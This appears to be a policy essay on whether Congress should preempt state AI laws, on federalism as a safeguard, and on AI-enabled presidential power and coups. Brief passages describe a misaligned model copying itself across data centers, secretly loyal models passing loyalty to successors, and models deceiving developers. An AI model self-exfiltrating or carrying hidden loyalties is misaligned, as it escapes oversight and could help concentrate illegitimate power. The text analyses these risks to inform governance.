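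His claim that waiting leads to worse laws is less convincing, because he gives no historical examples. Early laws can also be bad. Colorado was among the first states to pass a broad AI law and replaced it two years later.

McGuire and CCIA both fear that badly designed rules will slow American companies down and help China. CCIA expects state legislatures to pass such rules now, so it wants Congress to stop the states. McGuire wants Congress to regulate the companies before a crisis, because he expects the bad rules to come from Congress later. His proposals include government safety tests before advanced models are deployed, limits on AI surveillance, income support for displaced workers and stronger measures to keep American technology out of China. He thinks the last of these makes the others possible, because a larger lead gives the United States more room to regulate at home.

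The two positions conflict most directly over a temporary ban on state laws. In January 2026, CCIA and dozens of other groups signed Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), calling on Congress to preempt certain state laws for a limited time while it develops a national framework. If Congress took years to agree on that framework, many voters would have neither state nor federal protection, and the pressure McGuire describes would probably build faster.

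A federal law that set serious safety requirements and replaced state laws would give each side part of what it wants. Schruers said in December that the objective is a harmonized national approach, not preemption "for its own sake." The two sides would still disagree about how strict the law should be, because mandatory testing before deployment is hard to reconcile with Trump's minimally burdensome standard.

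### Which companies a patchwork hurts

The main reply to the patchwork argument is that only a few companies develop the most capable American models, and they can afford to follow several sets of rules at once. They already spend billions of dollars on training, and lawyers for every state would add little to that. If the lead over China consists of having the best models, compliance costs for smaller companies have little effect on it.

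Supporters of preemption concede much of this. The coalition accepts in its letter that large firms may be able to absorb the costs, and Cruz complains that only Big Tech can navigate a patchwork of state laws. Some frontier developers don't seem very worried about state laws. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that Anthropic has argued for interpreting preemption narrowly and leaving doubtful cases to the states. Even Leading the Future denies that it opposes state laws as such. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, told CNBC that the group supports New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers.

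The reply doesn't cover startups that build products on other companies' models, or the businesses and local governments that use AI for tasks such as screening job applicants. Organizations like these worried about Colorado's law. It also omits the consulting and accounting firms in CCIA's calculation. If the lead over China depends on how widely Americans use AI, costs to all of these organizations reduce that lead.

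It also leaves out small developers that hope to compete at the frontier. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race* quotes a speech in which Vice President JD Vance argued that restricting AI would unfairly benefit the companies already ahead. But Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican who opposes preemption, calls it a subsidy to Big Tech. Both could be right about different laws. A rule with high fixed costs favors large companies if it applies to everyone, but lawmakers can exempt small ones. For example, the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most advanced models, covers only developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

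Wealth doesn't help a company much if one state's law delays a release. If California required a year of testing before a new model could go on sale, most developers would probably delay their models nationwide or give up the largest state market. Cruz's committee objects to this possibility in arguing that no single state should set AI rules for the whole country. This is a stronger argument for preemption at the frontier than the cost of complying with a patchwork of state laws, but a different one, because companies would in effect face a single national rule set by California. How much such a rule would set the United States back depends on what it requires. California's current disclosure and reporting rules don't require developers to get the state's approval before releasing a model.

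## The view that internal division is a safeguard

Cruz and his allies worry that one state will set AI rules for the whole country, while many state officials worry that one administration or a few companies will decide alone how the country uses AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who used to work at Google, wants AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (Riccardi, 2026) describes how he made regulating the industry a centerpiece of his campaign for the state senate.

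Democrats and Republicans both hold this view. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, 260 state legislators from all 50 states signed a letter against it, according to *Federalism & Algorithms* (2025), by Washburn University law professor Rubenstein. He thinks Americans are far from agreeing on what AI policy should achieve. Until they do, he argues, federalism ensures that "no single entity, institution, or individual has unfettered control over the future."

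Most people who hold this view would still accept a federal law. According to Keith, Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), said on a December panel with Fiefia that Congress should identify the strongest state protections and match them. The Center for American Progress, in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025), calls for a federal minimum standard that states can exceed.

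The case for internal division as a safeguard combines three arguments: states can test rules that Congress later copies, having several centers of power makes it harder for anyone to control advanced AI alone, and one institution can act when another fails to. These arguments rest on different premises, so evidence for one may not support the others.

### States as laboratories

In *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a license to make and sell ice. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in dissent that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country." Fiefia uses the same idea when he calls the states "laboratories of democracy."

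For this to work, states have to try different rules, and lawmakers have to be able to see the results and be willing to copy what succeeds. The effects also have to stay mostly inside the state, which is Brandeis's condition about risk. Rubenstein adds that states can experiment at the same time, so the country learns faster than it would from one national rule. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) likewise describes speed and locality as the states' advantage.

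California's limits on car emissions are a good precedent. The state issued the country's first limits in the early 1960s, in response to smog over Los Angeles. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes how carmakers began asking for national standards once New York and Pennsylvania considered their own rules. Congress authorized federal standards in 1965 and overrode state ones in 1967, but let California seek a waiver to keep stricter limits.

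That took several years. At the December panel, Fiefia objected to a proposed three-year ban on state laws by saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI." If that is right, three years is also too long to wait for the results of a state experiment.

Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination would have been the most ambitious state experiment on AI, but the state replaced it before it was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. Other states therefore learned nothing about whether such a law reduces discrimination.

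Legislators can learn from a bill that never becomes law. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on extreme risks from AI. Rubenstein argues that because the bill had a real chance of passing, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had to oppose it openly, after they had expressed support for government oversight in congressional hearings. Legislators learned a lot about the companies from this, but not which rules work.

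The main objection is that the effects of AI don't stay in one state. Nicastro (2025), in *Strangling AI, One State at a Time*, quotes the technology policy analyst Neil Chilson, who is worried about rules that spread: "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment." The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025) observes that in a digital economy, nearly every law about people in one state may affect people elsewhere.

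Danger spreads in the same way. If a company in a lightly regulated state releases a model that helps someone make a pathogen, strict laws in the other 49 states won't contain the outbreak. Fiefia accepts this and would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, while states handle deepfakes, fraud and children's safety online. The Washington Examiner's *Federalism doesn’t end with artificial intelligence*, a conservative defense of state AI laws, also leaves certain national security matters to the federal government.

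The laboratory argument is therefore much better suited to chatbots and hiring software than to frontier models. If every frontier developer follows California's rules nationwide, there are no unaffected companies to compare them with. Rubenstein concedes in a footnote that if the strictest states set the national standard, the laboratories start to look like "a single lab with multiple locations." Congress can still learn from California whether its incident reports are useful, but that tests only one rule, and the whole country is exposed to the result.

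### Several centers of power

James Madison defended divided government in *Federalist 51* (1788) with the line "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He expected officials in each branch and level of government to resist encroachment because their own power was at stake, so the system would not depend on their being good people.

The argument also applies to AI companies, which control models, computing power and expertise that officials lack. A president who wants to use AI against his opponents would need cooperation from companies as well as agencies, and the courts, Congress or a state might interfere. This protects people only if these centers of power have different interests and some means of resisting each other.

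Party loyalty can weaken the division. In February 2026, the White House called Fiefia's safety bill "unfixable" in a one-sentence memo to Utah lawmakers, according to an opinion article in Deseret News (2026). Fiefia withdrew the bill this year but plans to bring it back. A Republican legislature has obvious reasons to avoid a fight with a Republican president, though the memo may not have been decisive. Rubenstein finds that preferences on AI regulation often follow party lines more than state borders, because national interest groups work through whichever legislatures are friendly.

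In 2025, 40 attorneys general from both parties opposed a proposed ban on state AI laws, and the Republican Governors Association asked Congress to drop it. The ban threatened the states' power, so this is the kind of resistance Madison predicted. The 30 Democratic governors in office from January will probably resist Trump on a wider range of issues, but they would be a weaker check on a Democratic president.

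Supporters of national rules quote Madison too. National Law Review's *Preempting Fragmentation* (2025) cites a letter to Thomas Jefferson in which Madison complained that separate state regulations were more likely to set the states against each other than to achieve their common aim. The two positions are compatible, because Madison wanted a national government that was strong enough to regulate commerce but whose power was divided to prevent tyranny. *Federalist 51* therefore supports dividing power over AI, but Congress could do much of that within the federal government.

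A deeper problem is that the checks that block abuse also block an emergency response. Suppose a misaligned model is copying itself between data centers, and the president wants to shut down every data center it might have reached. If he can do this on his own authority, he could also invent an emergency and shut down a company that criticizes him. If he needs approval from Congress, the shutdown may come too late.

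Congress could reduce this conflict by legislating in advance. For example, it could let the president order a seven-day shutdown and require a judge's approval for anything longer. A shutdown based on a false emergency would still do damage, but it would end after a week unless a judge extended it.

Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* considers decentralized power safer while AI is still new, though it acknowledges that spreading authority can slow down a future administration with good policies. It also expects that a crisis could force Congress to act, and cites the American Rescue Plan of 2021 as an example of bipartisan action, but no Republican voted for that law. Aschenbrenner gives a better example, the COVID relief of early 2020, which passed under divided government. However, Congress can agree more easily on sending people money than on which companies to shut down.

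### A second authority when the first fails

Asterisk borrows the term *graceful degradation* from engineering, where it describes a system that keeps working when a part fails, like an airplane that can land after losing an engine. Federal AI policy has relied heavily on the executive branch, so that policy can disappear when the president changes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that Joe Biden's executive order was the most comprehensive federal action on AI for only fifteen months, until Trump revoked it. State laws remain in force when a new president takes office.

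A backup is most useful when it fails for different reasons than the main system. Suppose federal officials would overlook or ignore 30% of dangerous models and state officials would miss 50%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 15%. But if the states rely on federal evaluations, they will also miss every model that federal officials miss, so both miss 30%.

States would therefore need their own information and expertise, and most don't have enough. Asterisk reports that most state attorneys general lack the technical staff to evaluate AI products used in their states. Fu and Phillips-Robins compare frontier AI with medicine and nuclear power, where the Food and Drug Administration employs thousands of scientists and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear facility. They expect federal agencies to find it much easier than states to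 recruit people who can judge advanced models.

There is also disagreement about whether companies can influence states more easily than they can influence Washington. *Risks of State-Led AI Governance in a Federal Policy Vacuum* (Kennedy, Okolo and Grillaert, 2025) warns that states may be less able to resist pressure from the AI industry. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Call for State Regulation of AI* quotes Rubenstein's opposite claim, that decentralized federalism is "more resilient to regulatory capture and institutional failure." A company can probably win over one state more easily than the federal government, but it would have trouble winning over fifty. But only a few states have laws relevant to frontier models, so on that issue a company has far fewer officials to persuade.

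Some kinds of oversight need less expertise. A state official doesn't have to understand a model to notice that a company never filed a required report. States could also rely on outside auditors. Utah lawmakers are considering whether to make audits mandatory, but they haven't settled how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

Asterisk proposes a federally funded network, based at the Federal Trade Commission, that would give technical help to state attorneys general and courts. According to Asterisk, this would probably require a Democratic president and at least one Democratic chamber of Congress, which rules it out before 2029.

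### A dangerous model and an unwilling government

Suppose a California company finds that its new model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Executives want to keep using the model for research and release it in two months. The White House knows about the danger and decides not to interfere.

Several other people have some power over the company. The times below are rough estimates.

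| Who | What they can do | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Company directors | Stop the work | The same day |
| Employees | Warn officials or the press | The same day |
| California's attorney general | Seek fines, or ask a judge for an emergency order | Days for an order, months or years for fines |
| Congress | Subpoena documents and hold hearings | Weeks |
| Congress | Pass a law over the president's veto | Months, if at all |
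| Other states' attorneys general | Sue under consumer protection laws | Mostly after release |
| Injured people | Sue for damages | After the harm |

California has less power to intervene than it appears to. Its reporting law, SB 53, normally gives large frontier developers 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But the law's definition of an incident mostly covers harm that has already happened and models that deceive their developers, so a dangerous ability found in a routine test might not count. The attorney general could seek a fine if the company broke its own published safety framework, but SB 53 doesn't let the state order a halt. A judge might grant an emergency order under an older law, but it's unclear how such laws apply to a model nobody outside the company has used.

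Employees may be the best hope, because everyone else can act only after learning about the model. According to Asterisk, many whistleblower laws protect only people who report a violation of the law, and building a dangerous model may not break any. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover warnings about serious dangers to the public. It would also let employees who face retaliation go to federal court if the Labor Department doesn't decide their case within 180 days. That would help if the administration were unfriendly to them, but the model in this example would be released long before the 180 days were up.

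The example partly supports the redundancy argument. If the White House held all legal power over the company, its refusal would settle the matter. As it is, a leak could lead to hearings, lawsuits and enough bad publicity to make the directors reconsider. But nobody outside the company has clear legal authority to stop the model quickly. Divided power gives many people a way to expose the danger, which may be enough if the company cares about its reputation and the model stays secure for two months.

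A state could close this gap by letting a court pause a model until independent experts have tested it. This would make the backup much stronger, but it would also let one state delay a model nationwide, which Cruz's committee fears.

### One project instead of many

The opposite design is a single government-led project to build AGI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares this with several competing projects. A single project would probably reduce racing between Western companies. It might also be easier to protect from theft, although it could attract more serious attacks. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralizing would probably be bad on balance because it would concentrate power, but considers the question very uncertain.

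AI companies have the technical skill to recognize misconduct at a competitor and a commercial reason to expose it. They also have to sell good models to stay in business, which gives the rest of society access to advanced AI. A single project could provide some of these benefits by letting many companies adapt and sell its models, and the government could bar the project from political lobbying. But Forethought points out that these limits would be policy choices, so leaders could drop them more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

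Several projects also mean several chances to build something dangerous. If each of five projects independently had a 10% chance of losing control of its AI, the chance of at least one losing control would be about 41%. The real increase in risk could be smaller, since companies using similar methods are likely to fail in similar ways, or larger if competition makes all of them less careful. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay against a single project, accepts that decentralized development may make it harder to maintain high safety standards.

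In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks what safeguards a centralized project would need, without taking a position on whether to centralize. If an engineer in the project she describes found the dangerous model during training, they could halt the run immediately through a designated colleague. They might then have an hour to justify the halt in a report to the compliance and risk teams, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior staff.

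The president could order a halt alone, but a board of technical experts, with binding authority from Congress, would have the final say on resuming. The board would need a supermajority to let a model move to the next stage of development, and the technical team would first have to make the case that this was safe. Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends auditors with AI expertise, a separate team to estimate risk, and a protected channel for dissent.

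Making work stop by default is a good answer to the objection that checks prevent emergency action. Tsebelis's veto players protect whatever happens by default, and private companies today can generally continue unless someone has the power to stop them. In the centralized project, work stops unless the board agrees to continue, so disagreement delays deployment. Congress could apply the same rule to private companies, without merging them into one project, by requiring approval before they train or use the most dangerous models.

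The safeguards are less reassuring if the president wants the model. One of Hastings-Woodhouse's precedents is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can be from one party. A president with a friendly Senate could still fill a board like this with people who share his view of the risks. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the dangers of concentrated power outside the scope of her proposal. If the board approved the dangerous model, no rival American company would have the expertise to show the public what the project had built.

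## The view that internal division leads to disorder or one-man rule

The most pessimistic view of domestic division is that AI could stop Americans from settling their disputes through institutions. Boards, auditors and rival companies could then no longer check power. Conflict over AI could turn into widespread disorder, or a president or other small group could use AI to overrule everyone else. Disorder could also lead to one-man rule, because it gives a president a reason to claim emergency powers.

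### Resistance to AI

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that many AI scenarios leave out the people who would fight back. He mainly criticizes two accounts of how humans could gradually lose control. Kulveit and colleagues describe AI replacing people in the economy, culture and government until institutions stop serving human interests. Kasirzadeh describes harms such as manipulation, surveillance and job losses accumulating until society collapses.

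All the feedback in both accounts makes the danger grow. For example, workers who lose their jobs to AI also lose influence, which makes it easier to replace the workers who remain. Jedlička objects that the same layoffs could lead people to strike, vote for restrictions or sabotage AI systems, any of which could slow the process.

Jedlička uses "mobilization" to describe how people form a view of what AI is doing to them, and movements then give them a shared identity, someone to blame and a set of demands. Whether AI caused a layoff matters less than whether the public thinks it did. Counter-mobilization follows when people whose income depends on AI, from company employees to infrastructure providers, organize to defend it. He imagines "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals" who increasingly define themselves by their opposition to each other.

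He sees early signs in hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt AI training data and the Writers Guild of America's 2023 campaign for limits on AI. He also cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, though he acknowledges their direct impact was short-lived. These examples are good evidence that people will resist AI, but they give less reason to think the resistance will succeed.

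### The social singularity

The *technological singularity* is a hypothetical point at which AI progress becomes fast enough to transform society. Jedlička defines a *social singularity* as "a social discontinuity generated by the anticipated or imagined approach of technological singularity." Society's response has to be powerful enough to redirect how AI is developed, deployed or governed, so ordinary protests and regulatory delays don't qualify. If Congress nationalized every large data center because it expected superintelligence within a year, that would probably count, even if superintelligence was decades away.

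The idea resembles a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. With AI, fear of a takeover could also prevent one, if it leads people to stop AI development in time.

Jedlička doesn't say how to recognize a social singularity in advance or how likely one is. He describes his framework as a way to widen the range of scenarios, and accepts that the forces it describes may take years or decades to have an effect.

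Jedlička's critique applies only partly to race scenarios. He thinks *AI 2027* may be closer to reality than the gradual accounts. The scenario already includes mostly ineffective resistance, but much less counter-mobilization, since no popular movement forms to defend OpenBrain. Movements also take time to grow, and the fastest advances in the story take only about a year. His critique is therefore most convincing if AI advances slowly or people start organizing long before the fastest period.

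He also expects conflict to vary by country. The European Union's labor protections and social security could soften the shock of job losses, and the Chinese Communist Party could suppress or manage discontent. The United States has weaker social protections and less ability to control discontent, so his reasoning implies that it is more exposed to conflict.

### Five ways AI could strengthen a president

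Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor and former Justice Department attorney, worries more about too much control than too little. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture published by the Institute for Law & AI, he argues that human limits, such as shortages of staff and time, have restrained presidents at least as much as the law has. He says AI could remove those limits in five ways, none of which requires AGI.

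One route to one-man rule is to make emergencies permanent. More than 40 national emergencies are in force, and courts usually defer to presidents who invoke them. Most past crises eventually ended, but AI gives foreign attackers new capabilities, so the threat might never go away. After a cyberattack on the power grid, a president could order AI surveillance of network traffic and financial transactions, then keep it running after the attack ended. Polarization makes this easier, because Congress needs two thirds of both chambers to end an emergency that the president wants to continue. But polarization also gives the president's opponents a reason to doubt the emergency and investigate it.

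AI could also let a president enforce laws against everyone who breaks them. Prosecutors now choose their cases because they can't pursue them all, and Congress set harsh penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would ignore minor violations. Rozenshtein imagines an AI system that finds every visa overstay and automatically starts enforcement. He thinks the Constitution might allow this because the system would treat identical violations the same way.

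An AI system that enforced tax law perfectly would catch a president's own donors, so in a polarized country he might be tempted to use it only on his opponents. Selective enforcement would be more dangerous than consistent enforcement, but much harder to defend as equal treatment. States run by the other party could also refuse to hand over records that the system needs.

Rozenshtein calls the third mechanism information dominance. The First Amendment doesn't limit how much the government can say, and AI makes personalized messages almost free. In his example, Congress investigates a presidential scandal in 2027. The White House uses an AI system to tell a worried parent in Ohio that the investigation threatens police funding, and to tell a law student next door that it violates due process.

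Polarization makes it harder for a president to persuade the other party's voters, but he may need only his own party's. Removing a president from office and overriding a veto both require two thirds of the Senate, so 34 loyal Republican senators are enough to protect Trump from either. Messages that keep Republican voters loyal would help him keep those senators' support.

In national security, AI that even its designers can't fully explain could operate inside classified programs. Legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls this a "double black box." Rozenshtein describes a military AI that detects a foreign probe of the eastern power grid and disables the attacker's military networks within three minutes. Congressional leaders learn about it later from CNN. But the president also has no part in the decision and hears about it at breakfast, so the example shows power moving to whoever wrote the AI's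 standing orders. Polarization has little effect here. Rozenshtein says the two parties agree on the threat from China, which makes it easier to argue that Congress would only get in the way.

The last mechanism is control over nearly 3 million federal employees, who may delay an order, interpret it narrowly or never hear about it. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort employees' replies to an email about resigning. A president could go much further by training a model on his speeches and orders, then using it to check every memo against his likely wishes. Seeing civil servants as partisan enemies would give him more reason to build this system, but it would also make them more inclined to leak its existence. Rozenshtein considers this the most dramatic of the five mechanisms because it would let a president use the other four through every agency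 at once.

Polarization may do the most harm by blocking reform. Rozenshtein suggests limiting emergencies to 30 or 60 days unless renewed and requiring Congress to authorize powerful government AI. But a president can veto limits on his own power, and each party likes presidential power when it holds the office. A law that took effect in January 2029 might be more likely to pass, since neither party knows whose president it would restrain.

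### AI-enabled coups

The president Rozenshtein describes mostly stays within existing law, whereas *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a small group could seize power by illegitimate means. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and coups can fail when they refuse. AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this obstacle. The paper describes three routes to power, and polarization affects each differently.

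- **Loyalty to a leader.** A head of state could have military and government AI systems built to obey him personally. His supporters might accept this if they feared the other party more than they feared a coup. However, a Congress run by his opponents could refuse to fund the systems.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside an AI company could train a model to serve them without anyone else knowing, and the model could pass this loyalty on to later models that it helps build. Few people have to agree to this plan, so polarization matters less. It would help if each party insisted on testing models from companies close to the other, but it would hurt if both dismissed warnings as partisan attacks.
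- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could keep for themselves an AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, cyberattacks or weapons design. Competing companies make this harder, because several of them may have similar models. Polarization weakens that protection if the leading companies all side with the same party.

### What cheaper persuasion does to a leader's incentives

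In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) asks whether leaders with cheap AI persuasion would want to polarize the public. In his model, a ruling elite chooses between two policies in each period. Its preference depends on circumstances, which can change between periods. The elite gains a benefit *H* if it gets the policy it prefers, which requires the support of at least half the public.

In Kunievsky's model, the elite can change the share of people who support a policy from *p* to *p′* at a cost of *c(p′ − p)*. Raising support costs as much as lowering it by the same amount, and large changes cost disproportionately more than small ones. Opinion then stays at *p′*. Kunievsky measures polarization by how close the public is to an even split.

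He proves that a single elite will either leave public opinion alone or push it closer to a 50-50 split, because an evenly divided public is easy to move to either side when the elite changes its mind.

Suppose 90% of people support policy A. The elite wants A this year, but there is a 50% chance that it will want B next year. Getting its way is worth 9 units. Moving opinion by 10 percentage points costs 1 unit, 20 points costs 4 and 40 points costs 16. The elite would not spend 16 units to gain 9, so it would give up on B. If AI halves every cost, moving 40 points costs only 8, and preparing becomes worthwhile.

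| Strategy | Expected loss before AI | Expected loss after AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leave support for A at 90% this year | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Reduce support for A to about 77% this year | 5.3 | 2.7 |

These losses combine the cost of persuasion with the benefits the elite expects to miss. Before AI, the elite does best to leave the consensus alone, but after AI, it spends about 0.9 units to weaken a consensus it currently agrees with.

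The result changes when two opposed elites take turns in power. The rival can then easily win over an evenly divided public, so each elite has a reason to build a majority large enough to be expensive to reverse. Kunievsky calls these positions "semi-lock" regions. In this version, which is closer to American politics, cheaper persuasion can increase or reduce polarization.

The model also leaves out much of what makes the United States fragmented. In it, a simple majority of the public is enough to set policy, with no Senate, courts or states to block it. Polarization means disagreement about one policy, so two parties that hate each other but agree on that policy would count as united. Only the elite in power can change people's minds, whereas real opponents would use AI to persuade people too.

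### Stories about the next few years

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is written as an investment memo from June 2028. In its scenario, a sharp improvement in AI coding tools in late 2025 leads companies to replace software suppliers and then office workers with AI. The workers spend less after losing their jobs, so other businesses lose sales, cut staff and buy more AI.

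Companies in this story buy AI to save money, even though falling sales would normally lead them to invest less. One cuts its payroll from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI budget from $5 million to $20 million, so its total costs fall. By June 2028, unemployment has reached 10.2%, stocks have fallen 38% from their peak, and the government is only starting to consider proposals.

Washington's slow response is the hardest part to believe. In VandeHei and Allen's *AI's biggest threats* (2026), an Axios newsletter, Neil Irwin questions the assumption that rising unemployment wouldn't lead to aggressive action, and the COVID relief of 2020 supports him. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* points out that the Internal Revenue Service already has payment details for a large share of Americans, so the main obstacle is political will. Another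 commenter argues that there is still reason to worry, because a 95% chance of an adequate response leaves a 5% chance of disaster.

Permanent job losses would also be a harder political problem than COVID. Congress could treat the pandemic as temporary and borrow to pay for relief. If AI kept moving income from workers to owners, Congress would eventually have to tax capital more, which the parties are less likely to agree on. The trading firm Citadel Securities disputed the essay's economics, which it blamed on ignorance of macroeconomic fundamentals, according to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

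Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) reported that the essay may have contributed to a market dip that week. That would be a small example of what Jedlička means by anticipation becoming a cause, though a market dip is far from a social singularity.

New Consensus, the think tank behind the Mission for America plan, tells a more hopeful story with a similar beginning. AI eliminates several hundred thousand jobs in most months of 2028, while free models undercut the leading AI companies and leave them unable to pay their debts. Kate Park, an engineer laid off by General Motors, becomes famous for an angry interview and wins the presidency as an independent. She announces that insolvent AI companies will become public providers, then asks Congress to pass a huge industrial program, but the story ends before Congress decides.

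Park's victory is the least likely step. Ross Perot ran as an independent in 1992 and won about 19% of the popular vote but no electoral votes. If Park did win, she would start without a party in Congress. The story also leaves out the negotiations in which other officials could block or rewrite her plan.

AI could also become another issue in the culture war. In this scenario, the conflict starts when automation mostly hurts liberal professionals and students, while business owners and blue-collar workers benefit from cheaper services. Professionals strike, students protest, and conservatives defend AI and use it to replace federal employees. AI-generated filings then clog courts and agencies, so activists on both sides lose faith in legal methods and some turn to violence, which at worst leads to civil war.

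This view depends on AI dividing Americans neatly by party, which it hasn't done so far. Among Democrats and their allies, VandeHei and Allen contrast the AI critic Bernie Sanders with Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, who is friendlier to the industry. On the right, the populist Steve Bannon opposes AI while Trump promotes it. Even public ownership of AI has some support in both parties, according to *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (Nolan, 2026). If voters in both parties come to dislike AI, their shared opposition could lead to strict laws with less risk of civil conflict.

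Axios' *Everything converges in 2028* predicts that such opposition will make the backlash worse. Several pressures arriving together would trigger the backlash: much more capable AI, an open presidential race, rising inequality and heavy government debt. Anti-AI candidates would emerge in both parties, and AI-generated misinformation would spread during an election that a few hundred thousand votes could decide. If AI also eliminated many jobs, the debt would limit government spending on the unemployed.

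Each of these is plausible, but it isn't clear that they would reinforce one another. Rapid growth from AI could ease the debt problem, as Axios acknowledges, and candidates who agree about AI may fight about something else.

### How much the past can tell us

American institutions have survived severe conflict before, including the Depression, the political violence of the 1960s and 1970s, and Watergate. They also survived the Civil War, which killed more than 600,000 people, so a conflict can be disastrous even if the country's institutions survive it.

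Rozenshtein finds some encouragement in this history. The Church Committee, a Senate investigation of the intelligence agencies, led to real limits on surveillance after Watergate, and lawyers later persuaded the Supreme Court to restrict detention after the September 11 attacks. Both corrections were slow. The FBI had secretly disrupted domestic political groups for about 15 years before the Senate formed the committee in 1975.

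Jedlička warns of survivorship bias, because societies' recovery from past technological upheavals doesn't guarantee that they will recover from this one. The American record would be a misleading guide if AI removed what made past recoveries possible. Congress and the courts had time to respond, which they would lose if a leader could use AI to entrench himself within months. People inside the government could expose abuses, which is harder if AI monitors their messages. Workers could pressure employers by striking, but a strike has little force when AI can do the work.

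Most importantly, AI would reduce a leader's need for human cooperation. In 1973 Richard Nixon ordered the firing of the prosecutor investigating Watergate. His attorney general and deputy attorney general resigned rather than obey. A third official carried out the order, but the resignations caused an outcry that helped end Nixon's presidency. An AI system built to obey the president would have carried out the order without anyone resigning.

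Soldiers, prosecutors and tax officials are still mostly human, so a president who wants to abuse his power has to persuade many people to help him. AI could erode this protection one agency at a time, through ordinary purchases that save money and attract little opposition.

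## Can Washington set one rule for all the states?

State governments are an obstacle to one-man rule, and Cruz and CCIA say they also hold American AI companies back. Both claims depend on the states keeping their power over AI, and Congress could take most of that power away. The Trump administration and its allies have been trying to limit it since 2025. They have discouraged some state legislation, but no federal statute has overridden a state AI law.

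### How preemption works

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law prevail when it clashes with state law. Courts recognize three kinds of preemption:

- **Express preemption.** Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate something. In 1978, for example, it barred states from making rules on airline "rates, routes, or services", as Fu and Phillips-Robins recount.
- **Conflict preemption.** The statute doesn't have to mention the states. A court sets a state law aside if nobody could obey both laws at once, or if the state law gets in the way of what Congress was trying to achieve.
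- **Field preemption.** Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that courts conclude it left the states no room. A state can refuse to allow new nuclear plants because they cost too much, but it can't write its own rules on reactor safety.

The second half of the conflict test gives judges the most freedom. Suppose Congress required a federal safety test for new AI models and California added its own. A company could obey both laws by taking both tests, but a judge might still find that California's test defeats the purpose of a single national review.

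An express preemption clause can set a floor or a ceiling. The federal minimum wage is a floor, because states can set a higher one. The national rules for nutrition labels are a ceiling, because Congress made them strict and let states enforce but not change them. A ceiling can also be weak. Less than a month after Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food took effect, Congress replaced it with a much milder national standard.

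Congress can't simply order the states to stop legislating. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that kept states from legalizing sports betting, because it gave orders to state legislatures instead of regulating private conduct. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that when Congress has preempted state rules on a new technology, it has usually replaced them with federal ones. A ban on state AI laws with no federal replacement would therefore be unusual and easier to challenge in court.

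### What a president can do without Congress

Under the Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, treaties and laws passed by Congress override conflicting state laws. An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies, and it can override state law only if Congress has given the president that power. No statute gives him a general power to override state AI laws. Butler, the director of EPIC, wrote in an op-ed quoted by Broadband Breakfast that the president lacks the authority to "eliminate" state laws.

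The president can still put pressure on states indirectly. The Justice Department can sue, arguing that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. It could argue, for example, that the law burdens commerce between states too heavily. In 2023, the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win by upholding a California law on pork, even though farmers in other states raise most of the pigs.

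Washington can also attach conditions to federal money. Congress normally sets the conditions, and an agency can add only those that the statute allows. Courts require conditions to be clear and related to the purpose of the grant. A state can refuse even a lawful condition and keep its law if it gives up the money, which a rich state might do.

Finally, a federal agency can publish a statement of how it interprets existing law. A policy statement doesn't bind a state or a judge, but a company challenging a state law can cite it. A state might also drop a bill to avoid a lawsuit.

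### The attempts since 2025

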